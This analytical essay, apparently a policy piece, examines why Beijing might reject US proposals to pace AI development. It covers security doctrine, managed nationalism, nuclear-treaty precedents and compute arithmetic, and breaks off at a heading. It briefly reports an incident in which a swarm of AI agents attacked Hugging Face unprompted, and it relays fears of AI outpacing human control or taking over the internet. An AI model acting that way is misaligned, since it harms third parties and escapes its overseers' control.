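2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign products.
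4. Countries with a lead in AI use entity lists and technology controls, in the name of national security, to stop others catching up.
5. AI unsettles society faster than laws and ethical rules can adapt.
6. AI changes warfare, as Chen thought the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran had shown.

The fourth of the list's six headings is about American export controls, and none is about AI systems escaping human control, which is among the risks that Western researchers discuss most. Chen counted the export controls as an AI risk alongside cyberattacks, which was consistent with his earlier writing. Jiang's *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (2025) reports that in September 2025 he called foreign suppression of China's cyber technology the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026)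 summarises an April 2026 article in which he listed the great-power technology contest among six threats to the country, along with terrorism, separatism and espionage.

Chen's remedies also combined safety with self-reliance. He asked for a platform to supervise AI security, better monitoring and early warning, stronger security reviews, specific laws on AI, and more research into computing chips and software (China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026)). He thus treats building better Chinese chips as part of the answer to AI risk, so an American proposal to limit Chinese compute in the name of safety would remove one of the minister's own safety measures.

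Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, interpreted the article as a red line before that month's talks with the Americans. He thought Chen was telling foreign rivals and Chinese companies that Beijing would never trade data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement, according to World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*. That reading may be too strong, because Chen also wrote in favour of international cooperation, and a security minister can be expected to describe AI as a security problem. Other parts of the government were talking about keeping AI under control. On 15 September Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said that the faster AI developed, the more promptly governments had to improve measures against losing control of it.

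### How an official would judge a safety limit

The party ranks neither development nor security above the other. Chen (2026), in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, notes that "upholding the coordination of development and security" is one of the principles officials must follow under the 15th Five-Year Plan. The principle does not specify how much development they may give up for a given reduction in risk.

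For many safety measures, they do not need to know. Rules against deepfakes, checks on foreign AI products and tests for dangerous cyber abilities all reduce risks on Chen's list without holding Chinese developers back much. Beijing would want most of them even without American pressure. An incident channel also fits easily, because a warning about an American AI agent loose on Chinese networks would help with Chen's second risk.

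Some measures reduce one danger but increase another. A ceiling on compute, for example, might lower the chance of a catastrophic accident, but it would also slow the industry that the party is counting on to end China's dependence, and it would restrict Chinese developers in roughly the same way as the export controls already do. An official trained in this doctrine would see a definite loss for China and an uncertain benefit shared with the whole world. Only very strong evidence of the accident risk would change that judgement, and Chen's list suggests that in September 2026 his ministry did not yet have such evidence or did not find it persuasive.

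The doctrine is also a simpler reason for refusing foreign inspectors than the memory of foreign privileges in Shanghai. An inspector in a Chinese data centre could learn which chips China has, how well they work and what they are used for. American intelligence agencies and the officials who write export controls would very much like to have this information. The United States would probably object to Chinese inspectors in its own data centres for the same reason.

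### What would distinguish strategy from humiliation

Most real proposals don't help show whether Beijing resists because of its self-reliance doctrine or because it doesn't want to appear to yield. Inspection is both burdensome and visible, so either explanation predicts that Beijing would refuse it. Ordinary talks impose little burden and embarrass nobody, so neither explanation predicts a refusal. Proposals that are burdensome but inconspicuous, or the reverse, would be more informative.

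Suppose Washington and Beijing were negotiating a secret limit on the size of training runs, low enough to slow China's best developers. If Beijing mainly fears looking weak, it might accept, since the public would never know. If it is following the self-reliance doctrine, it should refuse. Now suppose an American official publicly demanded safety tests that Chinese regulators already required. If Beijing is acting strategically, it should agree, because it would not have to change anything. If it fears humiliation, it would refuse or insist that the official retract the demand first.

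When China joined the WTO, Beijing met public American demands because it expected to gain, which comes close to the second case. That supports the strategic explanation, although it happened under other leaders and before the United States imposed large-scale restrictions on Chinese technology. The reaction to Amodei's essay is much weaker evidence. Foreign Ministry officials complained of "fearmongering", and the *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. But Amodei had asked for both a slowdown and continued chip controls against China, so Beijing had reasons of both strategy and pride to reject the essay.

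Even a purely strategic government would care about appearances. If Beijing gives way on something trivial after a public threat, American officials may conclude that threats work and make a bigger demand next time. It can therefore be rational to refuse an otherwise harmless request, and the refusal would look the same as one made out of pride.

These motives can be told apart by whose beliefs matter. A reputation for firmness depends on what Washington believes, so a concession made to Washington in secret damages it as much as a public one. Humiliation depends on what people in China believe, so a secret concession causes none unless it leaks. Fear of embarrassment at home would be the better explanation if Beijing regularly gave way in private on points it had refused in public, and strategy would be the better explanation if it were equally stubborn in both settings.

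However, a limit on AI training would be hard to keep secret. Hundreds of engineers would notice that their company had stopped building larger models, and each government would want proof that the other was complying. Because the Chinese public might find out, Beijing would have to consider its domestic audience even when making a purely strategic decision.

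## The view that Beijing uses nationalism and can restrain it

The better the party can steer public opinion, the less that opinion limits what Beijing can sign. Some observers think the party steers it very well. They say it stirs up anger at foreigners when that is useful and damps it down when it wants a deal, and that its diplomats cite the anger as a reason they cannot give way. If these observers are right, an AI safety commitment would do Beijing roughly as much political damage at home as Beijing allowed.

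The history of street protest gives this view a good deal of support. *Powerful Patriots*, Weiss's doctoral dissertation (2008), lists how the Chinese authorities responded each time. They tolerated anti-Japanese protests in 1985 and 2005 but banned them in 1990 and 1996. They allowed anti-American protests in 1999 and prevented them in 2001. In 2003 they banned demonstrations against the invasion of Iraq, then relented two weeks later. As of 2008, they had never allowed popular demonstrations over Taiwan, the issue Chinese nationalists care about most. A government that could not resist public feeling would surely have allowed those first.

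Official newspapers also change their tone to suit diplomacy. For the Wilson Center volume that Lucas Myers edited, the political scientist Christopher Carothers read 1,776 *People's Daily* editorials about the United States from 2004 to 2023. Criticism rose steeply starting in 2018–19, and in 2019 and 2020 the paper attacked American hegemony, values or decline once every 3.4 days on average. But the share of hostile editorials dropped in 2015 and 2017, when Beijing was trying to reset relations, and fell again in 2023 around Xi's November summit with President Joe Biden. These drops were short, and friendly editorials stayed rare.

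### How a protest becomes a bargaining tool

The Diplomat's *Jessica Chen Weiss* (2014), an interview about the book that grew out of her dissertation, presents her work as a challenge to the belief that the party can use or discard nationalism at will. But her theory, developed through a year of fieldwork and more than 100 interviews, is also the best explanation of how the party benefits from nationalism.

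The argument begins with audience costs, the support that leaders lose at home when they back down after taking a public stand. Elected leaders can use these costs in negotiations. A president may get a better deal by telling foreign negotiators that Congress would never accept a worse one. Chinese leaders face no such legislature and no voters, so the same claim from them is harder to believe. Weiss imagines an autocrat telling a democrat, "You may have Congress, but I have mobs!" and argues that protest can take the place of elections.

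The argument runs as follows:

1. Anti-foreign protest is dangerous for an authoritarian government. When the first marchers go unpunished, other people conclude that it is safe to join them. Citizens who came to denounce a foreign country may then discover that they share grievances against their own rulers.
2. Police can stop a march cheaply before it starts, for example by detaining the organisers the night before. Stopping protests that have already spread to several cities is much harder.
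3. A government that lets people march therefore takes a real risk, which it would probably avoid if it cared little about the dispute. Foreign officials can infer that it is serious.
4. The protests also make it harder to back down, because a concession might turn the crowds against the government. The other country then has a reason to concede something itself.
5. A government that wants to settle stops the protests early. It keeps its freedom to compromise, and foreign officials can see that it has done so.

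The fourth step depends on the foreign government preferring China's present leaders to whoever might replace them. Weiss thinks this is usually true, since a nationalist uprising would probably bring more belligerent people to power. A foreign government that wanted the regime to fall would have no reason to make concessions to save it.

Other scholars have simpler explanations for the protests. Some think the government cannot stop spontaneous outbursts, and others that it encourages them to distract people from problems at home. Weiss replies that neither explains why the police so often prevent protests. Still others attribute the protests to rivalry between factions. Weiss objects that protests happen only occasionally, although the rivalry is constant. This objection is less convincing, because rivals might wait for a foreign crisis they can exploit.

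Her theory implies that the party cannot easily have both perfect control over protests and a persuasive excuse for not yielding to foreign pressure. Allowing a protest supports that excuse only if the protest might get out of hand. If everyone knew that Beijing could send the crowds home whenever it liked, foreign negotiators would have no reason to take them seriously.

### The embassy bombing and the spy plane

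Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, applies the theory to two crises with the United States less than two years apart. She argues that Beijing's handling of protesters affected American officials' view of China's resolve.

The NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said its planners had used outdated maps, but few people in China believed this. The authorities let students march on the American embassy in Beijing and provided buses for some of them. Protesters threw stones and paint and kept the ambassador, James Sasser, trapped inside for days. Hu Jintao, then vice president, said on television that the government supported lawful protest, and warned against going too far. Officials ended the protests after Chinese television showed President Bill Clinton apologising.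 The United States later paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the embassy building. China paid $2.87 million for the damage to American diplomatic property.

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei. The American plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. This time the authorities prevented anti-American demonstrations, while state media mourned Wang as a martyr.

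Beijing had demanded an apology. The American ambassador eventually signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance, but it accepted no blame for the collision. Chinese officials translated the letter's wording with a more formal phrase that sounded like an apology, and Chinese media reported that the United States had apologised. American officials told their own public that they had not. Each government could deny that it had yielded, and Beijing released the crew. Protesters outside the American embassy scrutinising the wording would have made this compromise harder.

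The two crises fit the theory well, but they also differed in ways that have little to do with protest. In 1999 American bombs hit a Chinese embassy, whereas the 2001 mid-air collision was an accident for which each side blamed the other. After the collision Beijing held the crew and the aircraft, so it had plenty of bargaining power without protests. It was also close to joining the World Trade Organization and was bidding for the Olympic Games. Clinton expressed regret within about a day of the 1999 bombing, when the protests had barely begun, so they can hardly have caused his first statement. They may have helped China get the fuller apology and the money. The evidence is better on why Beijing allows or prevents protest than on whether protest wins concessions.

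### How officials manage anger online

Most nationalist anger in China now appears on phones. The party calls managing it "public opinion channelling", a term that Hu Jintao introduced in 2008 and that draws on China's long history of flood control. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* compares the system to a dam with hundreds of sluice gates. Officials can open the gates with a sharp statement, an inflammatory *Global Times* editorial, or an instruction to censors to relax.

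Much of the official material on Weibo, China's main microblogging site, comes from "Blue V" accounts, which are named after their verification badge and run by government offices, state media, companies and other organisations. *The Art of Storytelling in Authoritarian Regimes* (2025) reports that celebrities often repost and comment on this content, bringing it to people who don't read ministry pages. Commercial nationalist bloggers need less prompting because they earn money from advertising and sales to their followers, and attacking America attracts followers at far less risk than criticising the party.

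The platforms profit from the traffic too, but they have to satisfy the censors. One Chinese interviewee in *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations* (2025) said that social media companies often apply stricter rules than the government to avoid penalties. This is one person's impression, although the incentive is obvious. When a nationalist post disappears, outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether an official ordered the deletion or a nervous employee decided on it.

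Asia Society describes several cases in which Beijing amplified nationalist sentiment. In May 2012, during a standoff with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal, threatening editorials set off a wave of calls for war online, and China soon controlled the shoal. That September, official propaganda and looser censorship helped anti-Japanese anger over disputed islands grow into street protests. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host the American THAAD missile-defence system, official propaganda and social media influencers encouraged a boycott of Korean goods and tourism.

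Two crises on the Indian border show that Beijing can both use nationalism and restrain it. In 2017 Indian troops blocked a Chinese road-building project, and Beijing issued more than 20 official statements during the 72-day standoff. State propaganda warned that "the public's patience is running short". In 2020 soldiers died in fighting on the same border, and Beijing tried to keep the Chinese public from learning much about it. If public anger were driving policy, Beijing should have been more vocal in the crisis where soldiers died. Asia Society attributes the restraint to Beijing's awareness of how strong nationalist feeling was in India.

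Censors also restrain nationalists who cause trouble with other countries. In 2020 they closed social media accounts that had spread what they called "fabricated and misleading" claims about India, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, according to Majalla. In June 2024 a man stabbed a Japanese woman and her child at a school bus stop in Suzhou and killed the Chinese bus attendant who tried to stop him. Within days Tencent, NetEase and other internet companies announced that they were removing posts inciting hatred of Japanese people, though such posts had been easy to find on their platforms for years.

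### The reaction to DeepSeek

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released R1 in January 2025, a model that came close to the best American ones at a reported fraction of the cost. Feng Ji, the producer of the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, wrote on Weibo that it might change the nation's fortune. Gulf News' *Chinese citizens hail DeepSeek’s feat, gloat about US chip curbs* says excitement in China began building before investors dumped American technology shares on 27 January.

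Feng's post popularized the word *guoyun*, or national destiny, which comes from the old belief that a dynasty's fate follows the heavens. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek and Destiny* describes it as a word previously encountered mostly in costume dramas. CNN reported that one Weibo comment with over a thousand likes said the old guard might fall overnight, however powerful it was. Another user called the model the best new year gift and wished the motherland prosperity and strength. According to UTS's *DeepSeek*, Fiona Zhou, a technology worker in Shenzhen, saw so many posts about DeepSeek that she downloaded it and asked it to tell her fortune.

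Officials soon joined in. A media office in DeepSeek's home province, Zhejiang, praised the company, and state media and bloggers celebrated the model as a defeat for American export controls, much as they had celebrated Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023 (Reuters' *DeepSeek's global success received by Chinese with pride and glee* (2025)). Graphika, a New York company that analyses online influence campaigns, found that accounts belonging to Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media were promoting DeepSeek as a challenge to American dominance. Table.Media's *Social media* (2025) inferred from this that the effort was coordinated.

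In March 2025 Foreign Minister Wang Yi dismissed the American controls at a press conference, saying "Where there is blockade, there is breakthrough" and comparing Chinese technology to Nezha, a mythological hero who soars into the heavens. The government also signalled more state finance for technology. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that DeepSeek had persuaded policymakers to push hard on technology immediately, according to GZERO Media's *How DeepSeek changed China's AI ambitions*.

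The party does not seem to have created this enthusiasm. Users and entrepreneurs were already excited, and officials publicized their excitement and drew a political lesson from it. Pride in a chatbot is also much safer for the party than anger over an embassy, because it is unlikely to lead to attacks on consulates.

The lesson that blockades only produce breakthroughs may be inconvenient for Beijing later. Chinese readers who believe it might reasonably ask why their government should accept a limit on compute from the country whose blockade has failed.

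### What Douyin users say about America

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Short-Video Diplomacy*, collected comments on short videos about China and the United States, 1,158 from Douyin and 2,882 from TikTok, its version for users outside China. Of 211,090 comments on Douyin, 45.55% were negative about the United States and 11.19% were positive. American comments on China were almost the reverse, with 11.36% negative and 42.09% positive.

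Most of the Chinese hostility was fairly mild. Wei and colleagues classified 41.73% of all Douyin comments as criticism or complaint and only 3.82% as hatred. The largest group of comments, about 30%, concerned power and rivalry, including wars and America's debts. Almost as many concerned economic and technological ties, and technology was the most common subject in that group. Some users boasted that Huawei phones were far ahead, and one threatened to give up the iPhone if it stopped supporting updates to the messaging app WeChat. Others envied American life or proposed sending Chinese fishermen to deal with America's invasive carp.

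The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model labelled the comments. In a test sample of 1,000 Chinese comments, it labelled 45.6% as negative, while human readers labelled 40.1% as negative. The true share may therefore be nearer 40%. The paper is also inconsistent about whether richer provinces are more or less hostile, so its regional findings are unreliable.

A bigger problem is that the comments come only from people who choose to argue under videos, and only from posts that the censors left up. They show which opinions about America are common and permitted on Douyin. Wei and colleagues stopped collecting comments in September 2024, before DeepSeek's success, and did not ask what users thought of any agreement with Washington. A user who complains about American power might still be happy for the two governments to warn each other about AI accidents.

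### Telling foreigners that the public would object

In June 1987 Deng Xiaoping told visiting Japanese ministers that young Chinese, especially students, felt strongly about Japan. He said that if more problems arose, it would become impossible to explain them to the people or to control the people. Two years later he sent the army to clear the student protesters from Tiananmen Square. Weiss begins her dissertation by asking why a leader who could do that would plead weakness to foreigners.

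She answers that pleading weakness can be useful, and Chinese diplomats still do it. A negotiator who says "my people would never accept it" suggests that pressure is pointless, whereas "I refuse" invites more of it. Citing the public also makes the refusal sound less hostile, because the negotiator can hint at a private wish to agree.

The Asia Society tested whether foreigners believe such claims by surveying 10,852 people in 11 Asian and Pacific countries in the summer of 2022. Most read about an accidental collision at sea with a Chinese ship, while Indians and Kazakhstanis read about a clash between border patrols. In the scenario, both governments at first kept the crisis secret, and China privately threatened force and economic punishment. Respondents estimated how likely China was to carry out each threat and how likely it was to back down. They answered the same questions again after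 learning that Beijing had told the Chinese public about the crisis and reading about a threatening Foreign Ministry statement, a wave of warlike posts online or mass street protests.

The news led 43% of respondents to raise their estimates of China's resolve and 39% to lower them. More people lowered than raised their estimates of China's resolve to use military force. But they became more likely to believe that China would impose economic punishment and refuse to back down. Street protests were a convincing sign that China would stand firm, as Weiss's theory predicts, but the least convincing sign that it would escalate. Vietnamese respondents tended to see online anger as a bluff, perhaps because they live under a communist party that uses similar methods.

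Asia Society concluded that Chinese public anger is more likely to provoke foreigners than to deter them, but the margin was narrow. In the survey, nearly 20% of respondents became more favourable to sending military reinforcements and 17% became less so, while most did not change their minds. Every respondent received some kind of alarming news, so the survey cannot show how many would have changed their answers without it. It included no Americans and no questions about technology, and professional diplomats may judge these signals differently from ordinary citizens.

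A Chinese negotiator who said that the public would never accept American inspectors in a data centre might be bargaining, telling the truth or both. American officials could get some idea by reading the Chinese press. If state media had spent the previous month attacking inspections, the negotiator's own government would have helped create the public opposition. The Americans could also ask, as Asia Society recommends, why the authorities cannot shift public opinion if it stands in the way of a useful compromise.

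### When anger outruns its sponsors

Critics of the managed-nationalism view accept that the party can usually stop individual protests or delete individual posts. They doubt that it can do so without political consequences, or that it can always predict how far people will go.

In 1985 the authorities tolerated student marches against Japan, which Weiss links to the pro-democracy movement of 1989. Local officials know that nationalist protests can turn against the government. Wallace and Weiss counted 377 anti-Japanese protests in 208 of 287 Chinese cities in 2012, and argue that their spread depended both on how ready citizens were to mobilise and on how much local governments feared unrest. Beijing may set the general policy, but hundreds of city governments have to carry it out while dealing with the protesters directly.

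Online nationalists can also attack targets that the party would prefer to protect. In May 2018, a month after Washington cut off ZTE, Chinese internet users accused the computer maker Lenovo of treachery because, in a 2016 vote on 5G standards, it had supported a technology backed by the American company Qualcomm over Huawei's. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, published a letter defending the company's honour, and Huawei publicly thanked Lenovo for its support. The vote was technical, and hardly anyone noticed it at the time. A Chinese company that shared safety data with Americans might face the same accusation years later if relations worsened.

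The boycott of South Korea backfired by angering conservatives there and strengthening the government's commitment to THAAD, although Asia Society thinks it may have discouraged similar decisions later.

Restraint also draws disapproval at home. In the essay that Majalla republished, Weiss reports that she and Allan Dafoe found more disapproval of the Chinese government among internet users after it let American naval patrols pass in the South China Sea. Beijing had tried to limit the damage by claiming that its forces had driven the patrols away. Such bluster gives Beijing time, though Weiss warns that it may make later compromises harder.

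The party's control of nationalism therefore seems to be good over days and weeks but weaker over years. Censors can clear nationalist posts from Weibo for a summit, but they cannot quickly change what decades of textbooks and editorials have taught people to believe. How hard an AI agreement would be to justify at home would depend largely on what Chinese media had already said about the idea. *Global Times* has reported the AI dialogue with Washington as ordinary diplomacy, so more talks or an incident channel would need little explanation. But the newspaper condemned Amodei's proposed slowdown. If Beijing agreed to a capability limit, the paper's editors would have to explain why China had accepted something similar, and censors would have to deal with readers who remembered the earlier criticism.

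## The view that limits on AI capability would keep China behind

The *Global Times* also objected to Amodei's slowdown on the grounds that if everyone stops where they are, the leading country keeps its lead. That argument would persuade even a government with no nationalist public to worry about. A Chinese official who believes it would refuse a limit on AI capability even if Washington obeyed it too.

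The argument overlaps with the self-reliance doctrine, which is about who supplies China's technology. But even if China made all its own chips, it might still have far fewer than the United States, and a freeze would preserve that gap.

### The nuclear monopoly and the ladder

Chinese officials made the same argument about nuclear weapons before China had any. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty didn't cover underground tests because nobody could detect them from a distance, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. The three countries had already exploded hundreds of bombs, mostly in the open air, while China was still preparing to test its first one on a tower.

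Five days before the signing, Beijing called the treaty a fraud. It accused the three powers of trying to consolidate their nuclear monopoly and restrain the countries they threatened. It demanded that every country destroy its nuclear weapons instead.

The suspicion was partly right. In June 1959 the Soviet Union refused to send China a promised sample bomb, citing its test-ban talks with the West. In July 1963 President John F. Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed little interest, and China tested its bomb in October 1964.

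Beijing also denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967. Other members had to give up such weapons, while the recognised states promised only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. The *People's Daily* called this another fraud by Washington and Moscow. But China was one of the five recognised states, so the treaty would have protected its position too. Fear of being kept behind cannot fully explain why Beijing stayed out until 1992. It also wanted to lead the countries without the bomb, and it distrusted almost anything the two superpowers had agreed.

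The economist Ha-Joon Chang made a similar charge about trade in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002). He took the image from Friedrich List, a German economist who wrote in 1841 that a country at the top kicks away the ladder it climbed so that others cannot follow. According to Chang, Britain and the United States grew rich behind high tariffs and then pressed poor countries to open their markets. Other economists, including Douglas Irwin, doubt that tariffs made America rich. The claim that large amounts of compute help a country build powerful AI is much less disputed, so the image may fit AI better than trade.

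It fits imperfectly, though. Chang's rich countries preached a rule they had not followed themselves, whereas Amodei wanted American companies to slow down first.

### Amodei's essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, since about the summer, AI systems had been doing more of the work of building their successors, and he feared this process could outpace people's ability to control them. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

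He proposed three steps. Each leading developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to The New Indian Express, he described four levels of coordination with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. He said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

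In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan reported. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and that a coordinated slowdown could give developers time for safety work without giving up America's lead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, describes these as two competing concerns, but to a Chinese reader they could easily look like a single plan to stay ahead.

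The timing was bad, because a few days earlier the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one. China's Commerce Ministry replied that many AI companies did it, and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". The accusation recalls the language of 1963, though the ministry may not have had the nuclear treaties in mind.

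### Beijing's reply

The *Global Times* responded to the essay on Sunday, 13 September, with its "Cold War playbook" editorial, which said that Amodei's real aim was to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies" and to shut China out of global governance, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. On Monday, Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interest. The Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan said the ministry had treated a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy.

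President Trump had dismissed the calls for a slowdown on Sunday, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". But his refusal did not change the *Global Times*' argument. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported Chinese experts' opinion that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused were both trying to contain China. An accusation made against both sides is very hard to disprove, so Amodei probably could not have avoided it by wording his essay better.

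Guo complained mainly about hostility and fear. Analysts quoted by the *Global Times* explained in more detail how a slowdown would favour the United States. Xiang Ligang, who writes on telecoms and technology policy, said Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation while asking for restrictions on its chips, computing power and models. Zhang Xiaorong, a technology analyst, argued in the newspaper's *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) that front-runners were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting institutional barriers.

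In the article where he listed export controls among the risks of AI, the State Security minister, Chen Yixin, also accused countries with an early lead of monopolising industry standards and building closed-source systems, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He was complaining about access to technology, not about a pause. But an official who already sees industry standards as a way to hold China back is likely to see an American limit on the pace of AI development the same way.

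### Why safety talk sounds like rivalry

Chinese analysts had reason to distrust the American executives, whose companies had commercial interests at stake. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The *Global Times* noted that the companies calling for a slowdown were also adding computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares. These interests do not show that the executives' safety concerns were false.

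Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI (AI for robots) at the Shenzhen Institute, said that once people describe AI as a technology that will decide national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". So the higher Amodei says the stakes are, the harder it is for Chinese readers to treat him as a private citizen with a safety proposal.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that many Chinese observers also misunderstand Americans like Amodei. Political analysts in Beijing study company accounts and opinion polls, and look for a coordinated plot against China. They often miss that an American can sincerely believe both that AI is dangerous and that democracies must lead in it. When the newsletter's writer explained this to a Chinese attendee at an AI conference in Seoul, the attendee asked whether there was really nothing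 else to it.

Some of the anger came from engineers who knew American AI research well. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on 13 September that Anthropic's permanent control of the most advanced AI would be as bad as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. The comparison was outrageous, but prominent Chinese media covered his post sympathetically, and most comments in China's online technology communities supported him. Liu himself called the competition a "cruel arms race" and expected AI to match his programming skills within a year, but he said that other companies would carry on if he stopped.

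Despite Beijing's anger at the essay, the two governments agreed on the incident channel later that month, so Chinese officials could evidently reject a slowdown and still discuss AI risk. In November, Washington restricted Chinese access to overseas data centres, as Amodei had asked. He may have had nothing to do with the decision, since members of Congress had wanted such a rule for years. But Chinese critics could now say that Washington had imposed the controls without the slowdown.

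### A worked example

Suppose that state A has 100 units of compute and state B has 10. The table shows what happens under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | A after three years | B after three years | When B draws level |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Both freeze at present levels | 100 | 10 | Never |
| No agreement; both double every year | 800 | 80 | Never |
| No agreement; A grows 50% a year and B doubles | 338 | 80 | After about 8 years |
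| Both limit growth to 25% a year | 195 | 20 | Never |
| Common ceiling of 100; B doubles every year | 100 | 80 | After about 3.3 years |
| Common ceiling of 100; export controls hold B's growth to 10% a year | 100 | 13 | After about 24 years |
| Common ceiling of 100; export controls stop B's growth | 100 | 10 | Never |

With a common ceiling, A is already at the limit and has to wait. B has 20 units after one year, 40 after two and 80 after three, and reaches 100 about four months later. This takes log₂(100/10), or about 3.3, doublings.

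Export controls change this result even if the agreement stays the same. Both states have the right to 100 units, but B cannot buy the chips or the machines to make them. If B's compute stops growing, B is in practice frozen at its current level despite the equal ceiling. This is the most serious Chinese objection to combining a limit on AI with chip controls, and simple arithmetic supports it.

The table also shows a weakness in the general claim that freezes lock in a lead. A freeze deprives B of a chance to catch up only if B would otherwise have grown faster than A. If both states would otherwise double their compute every year, B stays at a tenth of A's level with or without a freeze, and without one the absolute gap grows from 90 units to 720 in three years.

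The actual gap is close to the one in the example. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts America's advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. If China doubled its compute every year under a common ceiling, it would need about 3.2 years to close the first gap and four to close the second. China might not manage that pace with domestic chips alone, since Huawei already cannot meet demand.

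### American plans to slow down and stay ahead

Supporters of pacing say openly that Americans hope to keep their lead during a slowdown, and Chinese analysts can read this for themselves. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States can slow down and stay ahead because its real advantage is compute. He suggests that it could use, say, twice as much compute as China on research, which would increase its lead, and use the rest for safety and security. ChinaTalk's article concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think.

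These writers are trying to persuade Washington, where many politicians will reject any plan that seems to help China. But Chinese officials can read them too, and the argument that a slowdown would keep China behind makes it less acceptable in Beijing even as it makes it more acceptable in Congress.

It is especially hard to persuade the country that is behind to accept a speed limit on AI. If both countries limit their growth to 25%, the one behind never catches up. Amodei modeled his proposed speed limit on AI that improves itself on the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles in the 1970s. But the Soviet Union accepted those caps only after it had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles, so they are a poor precedent for asking China to accept a limit while it is behind.

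Satellites could count those missiles, but The New Indian Express points out that nobody can measure an AI's rate of self-improvement from outside, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. This matters more to the country that is behind, since undetected cheating by the leader would widen the gap.

Amodei's second essay on pacing lists five elements that he thinks AI legislation should contain at a minimum, including a speed limit, according to the blogger thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. An American law that slowed American companies first would partly answer the complaint that others bear the burden of American safety, but Beijing would still object to the chip controls.

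### How a common ceiling could answer the objection

A ceiling on what models can do would be much better for China than a freeze on compute. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by ChinaTalk, which adds two months to account for models that American companies have not released. If both countries agreed to build nothing more capable than today's best American model, Chinese developers might catch up in under a year.

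The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in compute, partly because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power and partly because Chinese developers learn from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without distillation and other ways of following the leader. Even that gap is much shorter than the 3.3 years in the compute example.

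But even if both countries had equally capable models, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI systems as China in its economy and armed forces. Parrack also calculates that if China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for using AI. A Chinese official who expects power to come from the number of AI workers a country can run would still see a limit on model capability as confirming China's second place.

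Washington could remove much of the objection by letting China buy chips up to the ceiling. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, promising civilian nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. But the chips would also help the Chinese armed forces, and Amodei asked Washington in his essay to do the opposite. Lizzi Lee asked in the Los Angeles Times what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the compute needed for the best models.

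*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Simon Goldstein, 2026) accepts that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. Salib and Goldstein want Washington to be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual agreement. Such a threat might change Beijing's strategic calculation, but it would also make even a fair agreement look like surrender.

### The danger to China itself

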